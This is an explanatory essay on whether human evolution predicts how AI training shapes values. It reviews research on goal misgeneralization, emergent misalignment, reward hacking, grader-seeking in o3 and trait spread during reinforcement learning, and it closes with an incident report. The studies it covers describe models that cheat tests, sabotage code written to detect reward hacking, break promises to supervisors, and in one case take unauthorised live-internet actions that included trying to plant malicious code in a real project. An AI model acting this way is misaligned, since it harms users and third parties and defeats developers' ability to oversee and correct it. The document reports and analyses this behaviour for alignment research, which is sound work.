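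Byrnes, who studies neuroscience and AI safety, argues that AGI will not meet all three conditions. Engineers designed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, rather than by running an evolutionary search through possible bodies. Researchers have likewise written their learning algorithms themselves. Automated search works best for programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms less well because they may run for weeks on a supercomputer, and they work by a few simple principles that people can write down.

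Present-day language models fit the three claims better than this suggests. People wrote the learning algorithm, but gradient descent produced the network's inner workings, which the developers only partly understand. The finished model answers questions with its weights fixed. Byrnes recognised that GPT-3, an early language model, worked this way, but he expected AGI to keep changing its weights while it thought, as a brain does. His objection is therefore partly a forecast about future systems, and language models have become far more capable since 2021 with their weights still fixed during use.

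### Genome as code

Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code for a training run, a lifetime to the run itself, an adult to the trained model, and natural selection to the engineers. The code for a program that learns to play Pac-Man specifies how the network learns and what earns points, but contains no strategy for the game. Similarly, the genome builds a brain that can learn and a tongue that responds to sugar, but contains no liking for ice cream. A child acquires that liking by eating ice cream and enjoying it.

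On this view, people don't simply want whatever would reward them most. Byrnes observes that he doesn't want cocaine, although it would strongly stimulate his brain's reward system. A network trained with rewards might likewise come to value things that accompanied the reward without wanting the reward itself.

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, also argues that human learning is the better comparison. Let *V* be a person's values, *L* the way their brain learns, *R* their innate rewards, *E* their environment and *H* the evolutionary history behind their genes. Pope's main point amounts to

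P(*V* | *L*, *R*, *E*, *H*) = P(*V* | *L*, *R*, *E*)

He argues that once we know how someone learns, what rewards them and what they have experienced, we learn nothing more about their values from their evolutionary history. He adds that humanity evolved only once, in conditions we know little about, whereas billions of people are learning now and researchers can study them directly. When forecasting how AI will turn out, he gave evolution about 4 per cent of the weight and human learning about 60 per cent. He later shifted more weight to results from machine learning itself.

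One commenter replies that people differ little in intelligence compared with the range from simple animals to humans. We may therefore learn little from billions of human lives about how values change when ability increases enormously, which is the subject of the argument from evolution. Another commenter asks about a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up in human society. Pope agrees that it would probably learn very different values, because it would lack human reward circuits. A good upbringing is not enough if the rewards are wrong, so AI developers would have to choose both well.

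### Separate training runs

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the Stone Age as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope objects that nobody alive today grew up in the Stone Age. A modern brain starts afresh and learns from different experiences than a forager's brain did. In machine-learning terms, these are two runs of much the same program on different data. A modern child's taste for ice cream therefore doesn't show how a forager's settled tastes would carry over to a supermarket.

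If Pope is right, human history is not an example of a system that finished learning and then went wrong in new conditions. An adult who moves to a very different society would be a closer parallel, but that adult would keep learning, while a typical language model's weights stay fixed during use.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is not reassured by this, because if values depend so heavily on the details of training, each new model, with greater abilities and different data, could turn out differently from the last. Under Pope's matching, humans did not start with the right values and then lose them, which removes one reason for pessimism. But it also means that developers cannot treat one model's good behaviour as evidence about its successor unless they know which features of the training produced it.

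### Selective breeding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection because developers shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, he would expect it to fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

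Breeders can also select against traits that natural selection tends to favour. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on how far natural selection can help us understand advanced AI, describes natural selection as a ruthlessly competitive process in which cooperation evolves only under specific conditions. According to the paper, even aliens that evolved this way would plausibly share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, so they can favour gentle ones, as Belyaev did with his foxes. Most dog breeds seldom attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

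A MIRI employee answers this with the example of the tiger. Its prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage produced a coat that is conspicuous to humans. Selection never tested how the coat looked to us. Training may similarly produce traits that nobody thought to test, and these could become important later. A network starts as random numbers, whereas dog breeders start with a familiar animal that can vary only so much, and even they produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

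A critic of the tiger example points out that developers can give a network billions of examples of the behaviour they want, while no breeder could produce a dog that speaks English. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns that fit their data, so they are unlikely to learn an arbitrarily strange one. On this account, the main danger is that a wrong simple pattern fits the data as well as the right one.

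Breeding is also limited because breeders never see how a dog would behave if it had power over its owner, and better examples may not remove this limit. A superintelligent dog might love people and still replace them with creatures that were happier to play all day. Developers also cannot easily stage a convincing test of what an AI would do with unlimited power, because an AI clever enough for the test to matter might realise it was a test.

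### A small genome and a large network

Natural selection and gradient descent differ greatly in how much they can specify. The human genome has about three billion bases, each of which can take one of four forms and so carries two bits of information:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about 1,080 times as much as the human genome. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, whereas natural selection can influence a brain only through genes that affect how it grows and learns.

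Yudkowsky and Soares disagree that this is an advantage for developers in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their book's supplement. Early humans did better if others saw them as friendly and honest. The genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, and people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. In their view, the simplest solution was for people to really care about their friends. A network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could learn what a friendly person would say in each situation without caring about anyone.

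The argument is plausible, but it weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's original analogy. If real friendship arose because the genome was small, then humans are a special case, and their history is a less reliable guide to what gradient descent will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares do advise caution with biological comparisons, and they note that lions often kill other lions' cubs, so a small genome is not enough to make a creature kind.

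A network with room for many separate patterns won't necessarily use it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias toward simple solutions, but think natural selection's is much stronger. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this bias is in networks, since it can't be inferred from the size of the genome.

### Concepts that training can use

The breeders' equation, *R* = *h*² × *S*, can express Carlsmith's objection that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Nobody cared about fitness as such, so there was no variation in how much people cared about it. The selection differential *S* for that trait was therefore zero, and so was the response *R*, however useful the trait would have been.

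A language model, by contrast, learns about honesty from novels, court judgments, philosophy and everyday arguments. Further training can then draw on a concept the model already has. Carlsmith cites the models' ability to take on detailed human characters, and the reasonably human-like concepts that researchers have found inside networks. He is still not persuaded that a model's motives will be fully human, and finds it plausible that some will be strange.

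The usual reply is that understanding a value differs from having it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a model can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. A model also learns concepts its developers don't want it to act on, such as "whatever the rater will approve of". Models' habit of flattery may be an example of acting on that concept.

In the comments on Pope's essay, Wei Dai and Nora Belrose disagree about what evolution's reliance on indirect motives implies. Dai suspects that natural selection used motives such as hunger and lust because instilling a concern for fitness itself was too hard. He concludes that someone who finds alignment too hard can choose an easier target. Individual failures also mattered less in natural selection, because it had millions or billions of attempts and any one of them was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

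Belrose thinks fitness is an unusually difficult target because its results appear only over generations, while a person finds out almost at once whether a meal was good. She thinks human values are easy to learn, because life provides frequent feedback about food, love and revenge. She sees evolution as evidence that alignment should be easy.

Dai's counterexample is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who cares about the resources that humanity may fail to use over cosmic timescales, although nobody gets frequent feedback about that. Belrose answers that people acquired such concerns through thousands of years of culture, and that developers can train a model to imitate the thinking that leads to them. This may work for goals that people can describe well. But Dai also values doing what is right and reaching correct philosophical conclusions, and professional philosophers disagree about what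 either involves. For values like these, the training text will contain many competing concepts, and developers may not know which to reinforce.

The difference Carlsmith identifies still favours developers, who have at least a chance of instilling honesty. To do so, they need training data that reward honest answers even when a different answer would please the rater more.

### A fast learner inside a slow process

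Pope thinks human abilities jumped because of an extreme imbalance between learning in the brain and natural selection. By his count, a brain makes more than a billion updates in the time that selection takes to act once. He argues that developers could cause a jump in the same way only if they created an inner learner whose training objective did not include human values, gave it billions of times as much optimising power as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a manufacturer fitting its cars with landmines instead of hubcaps, which would give other manufacturers no reason to worry that their own cars will explode.

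Researchers have tried milder forms of two-level training. In model-agnostic meta-learning, an outer loop looks for starting weights from which an inner loop can learn new tasks quickly. The original version used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner loop as in the outer loop, far below Pope's ratio of a billion. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

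Mowshowitz thinks Pope's conditions are too strict. A dangerous inner learner would be just as dangerous if it arose by accident. It would need only enough of an advantage to outdo the process meant to control it, not a billionfold one. Supervision could also be present but inadequate. These are fair criticisms, but they move the argument away from the human precedent, because human evolution had no overseers. Whether overseers can control a system moderately faster or cleverer than they are depends on the system and the overseers.

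Reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of working before they answer, may bring back part of the two-level structure. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B performs at most about 500 operations in sequence for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so a chain of 10,000 tokens would allow about five million. If training rewards only the final answer, the model does a great deal of thinking between one weight update and the next. One reader of Pope's work suggested that very long chains on hard problems roughly meet his three conditions.

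Another reader gave two reasons why a chain of reasoning differs from a lifetime. Developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, while animals do not pass on their experiences through their genes. The model also keeps its knowledge of human values when a chain ends, whereas a newborn has to learn them from scratch. The first advantage depends on the reasoning staying readable, which is not guaranteed. Carlsmith shows a transcript in which an OpenAI model repeats odd phrases such as "disclaim marinade" while considering whether to give a false answer.

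### Does explaining the human jump make it irrelevant?

Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should not use evolution to forecast AI. Mowshowitz objects that this would rule out most arguments from history. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, everyone would have taken this as reassuring evidence about AI. Since the actual history was the opposite, he concludes that it must be at least somewhat worrying.

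The logic is sound, but it does not show how worried to be. Let *H* be the hypothesis that an AI's abilities will jump and its values will fail to follow, and let *E* be the history that actually occurred. Before we learn which history occurred, our probability for *H* has to equal the average of what it would become in either case:

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* | not *E*)

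Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability for *H*, and the reassuring history would have lowered it to 30 per cent. If the two histories seemed equally likely beforehand, the actual one should raise our estimate to 70 per cent. But if features peculiar to evolution made the actual history 90 per cent likely, our estimate should rise only to about 52 per cent.

Mowshowitz is therefore right that explaining the precedent need not make it worthless, though Pope may be right that it adds little once explained. They disagree mainly about whether Pope has found the whole cause, and the long plateau in stone tools suggests that he has not.

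The human precedent Soares cites also can't establish by itself whether a particular alignment method will work. As one of his critics points out, any successful method will exploit some difference between AI training and human evolution. We therefore have to ask which difference the method relies on and whether that difference is enough.

### The designer who left for 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but he draws a more worrying lesson from the analogy he prefers. He imagines Ev, an intelligent but not all-knowing demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. Ev corresponds to the programmers of a future AGI, and the innate drives she chooses for humans correspond to the AGI's reward function.

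Ev first gives humans a powerful ability to learn, then adds drives, each for a sensible reason. Pain will teach them to avoid injury, a liking for sugar will lead them to nourishing food, and pleasure in views from high places will encourage them to scan their surroundings for resources and threats. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until they behave as she hoped, and leaves.

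When she returns in 2025, all the drives still work, but what people do with them surprises her. Some care intensely about their tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Others dislike parts of her design and change them, taking drugs to reduce their appetite or hormones to prevent pregnancy. People who enjoy exploring and beautiful views can now satisfy both desires by playing a video game indoors.

Ev, who stands for evolution in Byrnes's analogy, has seen animals behave unexpectedly before, usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived. This time, people changed their own surroundings. Ev could not have tested them with ice cream or video games because nobody had invented either. People had never explicitly wanted genetic fitness, which made little difference in her test environment but much more once they could remake the world. Byrnes also argues that many of their inventions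 stimulate evolved drives more directly than anything in nature did. He worries that artificial companions may do the same to the social drives behind people's most cherished values.

Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised if people one day replaced their DNA with another molecule. The story does not show that she failed, because she might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had wanted. Programmers who chose an AI's rewards carefully might be surprised too, and some surprises could be disastrous.

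The story does not depend on treating evolution as gradient descent, because Ev designs drives and lets people learn the rest. Pope's point about separate training runs does not defeat it either, because Ev is responsible for the drives that shape every run. But the story fits a system that learns from its own rewards after release better than it fits a language model with fixed weights. Another limitation is that Ev does not try to supervise her creations.

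### What supervision changes

Byrnes regards supervision as an important objection to his own story, because developers can test a system before release, examine its internals, watch what it does and correct it. He doubts that testing before release could ever give high confidence, since he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still can't predict what humanity will become. Close supervision after release makes a bigger difference, because Ev would have learned about contraception and video games when they first appeared and were still rare.

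Supervisors also don't need to know how to do everything the system can do. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one. Some researchers infer that alignment should generalise further than capabilities, because people's preferences already cover many things that nobody can yet do. An AI that was unsure what people wanted could ask them.

Byrnes replies that this assumes the system will remain willing to obey as it discovers new ideas and options, and that its supervisors will understand those discoveries well enough to have an opinion about them. That is realistic while people check most of the important steps, but less so if systems work alone for long periods in fields where their supervisors cannot follow them. Even perfect obedience would not protect people from their own bad decisions. Byrnes gives the example of governments funding dangerous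 virus research.

The philosopher William MacAskill lists several of the same advantages in his criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A defender of the book replies that it uses its evolutionary analogy only to show that training has a complicated relationship to the motives it produces. The case for catastrophe also requires that some of the complications are hard to notice or repair, and that others appear only after a system has reflected on its goals or built new systems. On this reading, supervision doesn't refute the analogy, but it does mean that the analogy can't establish how hard alignment is.

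### Comparing correction lags

The advantage of supervision depends on how quickly developers can correct a system compared with how quickly its situation changes. A useful measure is

correction lag ÷ time between changes that need correcting

Below 1, corrections can keep up on average. Above 1, uncorrected problems accumulate.

In human evolution, this ratio probably rose above 1 long before modern technology. The gene for digesting milk took about 5,000 years to become common under unusually strong selection. Between 600,000 and 100,000 years ago, a new kind of practice appeared about once every 15,000 years, which gives a ratio of about one third. After that, new practices appeared at least once every 2,000 years, which gives a ratio of 2.5 or more. These ratios are rough, because many practices needed no genetic response and changes in motives may have taken longer than the change in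 digestion.

Developers can correct faults far faster than natural selection can. If they need three months to notice a fault, retrain the model and replace the old version, and important new abilities appear every six months, the ratio of correction time to the time between new abilities is 0.5. If AI systems speed up research until new abilities appear every month, and corrections still take three months, the ratio rises to 3. Developers would then face a problem similar to natural selection's, even though their corrections were thousands of times faster. But if AI speeds up testing and retraining by the same factor, the ratio stays at 0.5.

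Corrections also have to survive later changes to the system. Pope lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in building and training models. He does not expect any of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, though some of the 88 pairs would need ordinary engineering work. He is less confident about methods that depend on a network's internal structure, and about systems that repeatedly generate their own training data. Mowshowitz replies that combinations that work in today's systems may fail in far more capable ones. Researchers can easily test Pope's claim for any pair by measuring whether the advance weakens the technique.

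In one respect, natural selection corrects faults more reliably than developers do. If a motive leads people to have fewer surviving descendants, selection acts against any genes behind it, whether or not anyone notices the problem. Developers have to notice a fault before they can fix it, and a capable system might hide one from them. They can therefore correct a fault quickly only if it appears before the system is able to prevent retraining.

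## Do trained values hold as AI systems become more capable?

Developers can correct a model's faults far faster than natural selection corrects an animal's, but they would have fewer to correct if good values generalised to new situations on their own. Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, argued in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that values should generalise more easily than capabilities, the reverse of what Soares predicts. His main reason is that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. For example, most people can see that a patient has recovered, but few could have cured the patient.

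### Judging an outcome and caring about it

Millidge adds that people write about their values all the time, so a language model learns a great deal about them by learning to predict text. Yudkowsky's own reason for the asymmetry, that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, supports this part of the argument, because what people want is a fact about the world. A model that gets it wrong will mispredict what they write. Acting effectively for long periods in a complicated world takes more skill than learning what people value. Millidge's evidence was that the AI agents of 2024 struggled with long tasks, although the models behind them could discuss ethics fluently. Agents have since become much better at such tasks, so this evidence is now weaker.

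A system can know what people want without wanting it too, just as a fraudster can understand a victim's wishes without sharing them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that neural networks' bias towards simple solutions helps intelligent behaviour generalise to new tasks, but argues that it helps good values less. On this view, the main danger is that a model will understand what its supervisors want but pursue something else. General problem-solving skill is useful for almost any goal, so training on many tasks can keep improving that skill whatever goal the model ends up with.

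Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, illustrate the difference. A jailbroken model will give instructions it would normally refuse to give, while remaining about as competent as before. But people have to search for these prompts, so jailbreaks show how well values hold up under deliberate attack, which is a harsher test than an unfamiliar situation.

Even a good judge becomes less reliable when a powerful system searches for plans that the judge will approve. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If a system puts forward ten harmful plans, the judge will almost certainly reject them all. If it searches through a million such plans, about a hundred will pass. A system that gets better at searching therefore needs a better judge, and Millidge's argument does not guarantee that the judge will improve fast enough.

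Millidge gives a good reason to expect that models will learn what people value, but only experiments on models' behaviour can show whether they act on what they have learned.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The early experiments used small game-playing agents because researchers could measure an agent's skill and its goal separately. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns it 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

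Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. If the agent died or got stuck, they took it to lack the ability to play the new level. If it ran to the end without collecting the coin, they took it to be using that ability for the wrong goal. The agent often ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same points in training as going to the coin.

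In a maze game, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. This was a mistake only if its designers cared about lines rather than yellow things, and the agent could not have learned from its training which they cared about.

A success rate alone can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right. The agent then got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the new levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect it by accident. The small difference could come entirely from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

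The coin game fits the evolutionary argument well in one respect. As with Yudkowsky and Soares's barn painter, two goals led to the same behaviour in training, and the agent learned the wrong one. But only the levels changed between training and testing. The agent did not become more capable, so the experiment does not test whether growing ability makes values fail.

More varied training also largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels, and agents trained with a larger share made the mistake less often. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last 20 per cent of the level went on to find them anywhere in it. *CoinRun* also reports an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information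 about rewards, and that turned back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

In these games, the researchers knew which two goals the agent might confuse. Developers of language models often don't know which goals a model might confuse, so they may not think to vary the feature that distinguishes those goals.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A different problem is that training can change a language model's behaviour far more broadly than anyone intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The examples did not mention ethics or the future of AI. Yet when the model was asked eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 per cent of its answers were clearly malign, including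 some that recommended AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no malign answers.

The insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, and the resulting model did not become malign. The code helped these users, whereas in the original examples the same code betrayed the users' trust. This suggests that the original training had strengthened something like a general disposition to harm people, because that fitted the examples.

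The effect is uneven, partly because of the model's earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity while it read test questions, before any narrow training. The recordings partly predicted how badly the model would answer each question after that training. They also tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

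A similar effect can arise in the kind of training that developers actually use. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in reinforcement learning (RL) by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For instance, a model asked to write a program might make the program stop before the tests can fail. They gave a model documents that described such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, where the tricks worked.

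Once the model had learned to cheat regularly, other kinds of misconduct also increased, although the researchers had not trained them. When they asked the model to write code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work about 12 per cent of the time. Safety training on conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

That last result is among the better evidence for the values claim, because the safety training held in situations like those where the developers had applied it but did not carry over fully to others. The rest of the study, like that of Betley and colleagues, counts against any simple picture of values as shallow habits that stay where training put them, since bad conduct spread easily from code to conversation. Soares compared good reasoning to a well that pulls systems in, and saw no comparable pull on values.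 There seems to have been such a pull in these models, since several kinds of bad conduct appeared together, but it did not lead to what the developers wanted.

Developers may be able to use the same effect to limit misconduct. In another version of the Anthropic experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the class on computer security, the wider misconduct depended more on what the trained behaviour seemed to mean than on the behaviour itself.

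### Traits that spread without a reward

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more closely than text prediction does, because the model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the resemblance is exact in one respect. The spread of a trait during such training follows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

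Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

*T* is the average level of a trait in the model's answers, *s* is how strongly one answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The first term is the covariance between *s* and *ω*, which is positive if answers with the trait become more likely. The second term covers changes in *s* for the same answer. It is zero for any trait visible in the answer itself, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

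Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user. A training step multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.95, perhaps because flattering answers also tend to be more thorough. Flattery's share rises to 0.2 × 1.2, or 24 per cent, and the covariance is this 4-point rise. The odds of flattery rise by a factor of 1.2/0.95, about 1.26. If every step multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 72 per cent of answers will be flattering after ten steps. The same arithmetic applies to a gene with a 26 per cent advantage.

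Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker because it is not part of the reward. Their example is the long-tailed widowbird, whose tail they treat as a sign of fitness that does not itself bring more descendants. The example is awkward because males attracted more mates after a researcher glued extra feathers to their tails, which suggests that the tail itself helps them reproduce. The idea is still sound, and Soubki and colleagues first tested it on an artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward but was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. It could not spread if no answer had it.

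They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct hints varied between training runs, from 10 to 90 per cent. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints, changed each hint to a different wrong answer, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. The equation accounted closely for how much the model's sycophancy changed.

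Deference could spread here even though nobody has rewarded agreement with the user for its own sake. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that cannot do the sum gets more reward by following a user's hint that is usually right.

The equation explains changes but cannot forecast them, because calculating *ω* requires the model from after the training step. It would apply equally to a training run that made a model kinder. Developers can use it during training to find out which unrewarded traits are spreading. Training can involve a lot of selection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which the company's model Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Beam's abilities kept improving as Reflection used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

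### Learning what the grader wants

Varied training fixed the game-playing agent's mistake, but a language model can learn a goal that varied training does not correct. It can learn that some process scores its answers, and aim for a good score instead of what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same action whenever the scoring is correct.

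The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two aims by changing what models believed about the scoring. They wrote large numbers of fictitious articles and textbooks and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain feature in computer code and that users preferred the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If *f* is the feature, the measure is

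grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f*) − (rate of *f* when users prefer *f*)

A model that cares only about users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero. Both copies were exposed to a lot of text about the feature, so the comparison also removes the effect of that exposure.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, so reinforcement learning had not just made the model more obedient to everybody.

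In a test of honesty, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. An early version of the model broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The effect of the model's belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

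*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a more obvious case. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

The researchers checked their method on models whose behaviour they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

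These results support the worry that good behaviour in training may not reflect the values that developers intended. But the versions of o3 had no safety training, so they do not show how a finished product would behave, and the trend varied from test to test. The effect may also not occur in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including size and training tasks, so this result does not show which model is typical.

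Theory also gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as training grows more varied. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which a habit that works in one kind of task competes with reward-seeking, which works in all of them. In this model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

Training on many tasks can favour reward-seeking over habits suited to a single task, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each successful training step makes a strategy 5 per cent more common relative to its rivals, and reward-seeking starts out a thousand times rarer than each single-task habit. After 200 steps on one task, reward-seeking and the habit suited to that task have grown equally, so reward-seeking is still a thousand times rarer. If the 200 steps are instead divided equally among ten tasks, each habit grows in only 20 of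 them, while reward-seeking grows in all 200. Reward-seeking then gains on each habit by a factor of 1.05^180, or about 6,500, and ends up about 6.5 times as common.

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning (Apollo Research, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, 2026). This framework, too, predicts that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments.

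Trying to do what the user really wants also works almost everywhere, so variety should favour it as well as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, such as a program that passes the tests without working. Developers can therefore reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking by fixing their graders, but they can remove it entirely only if the graders make no mistakes that a model could learn to exploit.

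The human precedent fits this evidence badly. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness for hundreds of thousands of years without producing people who wanted fitness for its own sake. The late versions of o3, by contrast, moved towards the selection criterion, because a language model can represent the idea of a grader, whereas early humans had no idea of genetic fitness. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the concern to any AI that aims for whatever training selects for, with reward-seeking as one case. The human equivalent of such an AI would be the rare man who donates sperm under false names to have as many children as possible.

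This is a different route to the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A model that aims at approval may behave well while somebody is checking, but nothing in its training determines what it will do when nobody is. The o3 results also come closer than the coin game to testing the effect of growing ability, since later versions were more capable. But those versions had also had more practice at earning rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether capability or practice increased their focus on the grader.

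### Can developers train values that spread?

Good conduct might spread beyond the situations a model was trained on, as bad conduct can. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They wrote realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering, each designed to put pressure on a good trait such as honesty, fairness, openness to correction or willingness to admit uncertainty. A model given a small amount of reinforcement learning on these conversations did better on more than 80 per cent of over 50 tests of alignment and good conduct than a model given other training with the same computing power.

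This is direct evidence against the claim that training can instil good behaviour only where developers apply it. It does not test the more worrying case, in which the model becomes much more capable after the training.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the result with open models and their own training conversations, since OpenAI had not published the details of its data. They ran 100 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts (51,200 attempts in all). They succeeded with gpt-oss-20b, whose conduct improved in subjects left out of the training and held up better when prompts told it to play a malicious character. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

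Developers can also try to shape values before reinforcement learning begins, by training a model on documents in which AI systems behave well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that such documents affected the model's answers to questions similar to the training material, but the effect faded as the tests became less similar. In realistic conversations and tasks, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

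That result fits the evolutionary argument's prediction that trained values will be shallow, but it comes from one method and one model. The two OpenAI studies suggest that good behaviour may generalise further when a model practises it under pressure than when it reads about it, although the studies also used different models and data.

Many people would expect a value to generalise further if the model learns the reasons for it. A child who knows why medicines are kept locked away can work out what to do with a bottle of bleach, which a rule about the medicine cabinet doesn't cover. Neither OpenAI study isolates this effect. To do so, researchers would need to train two models on the same good conduct, explain the reasons to only one, and compare them in situations that neither the examples nor the reasons mention.

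### Conduct outside the developers' plans

Models sometimes meet unfamiliar situations that nobody designed to test their values. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of several AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, to find out what the models can do. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

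According to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 cases across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into a real software project. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the project's maintainer to accept its work. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. It was unclear how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

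AISI studied this question in October by replaying the scenario, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Mythos 5 did not attack less often when it was told that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Yet when AISI asked the model about the attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

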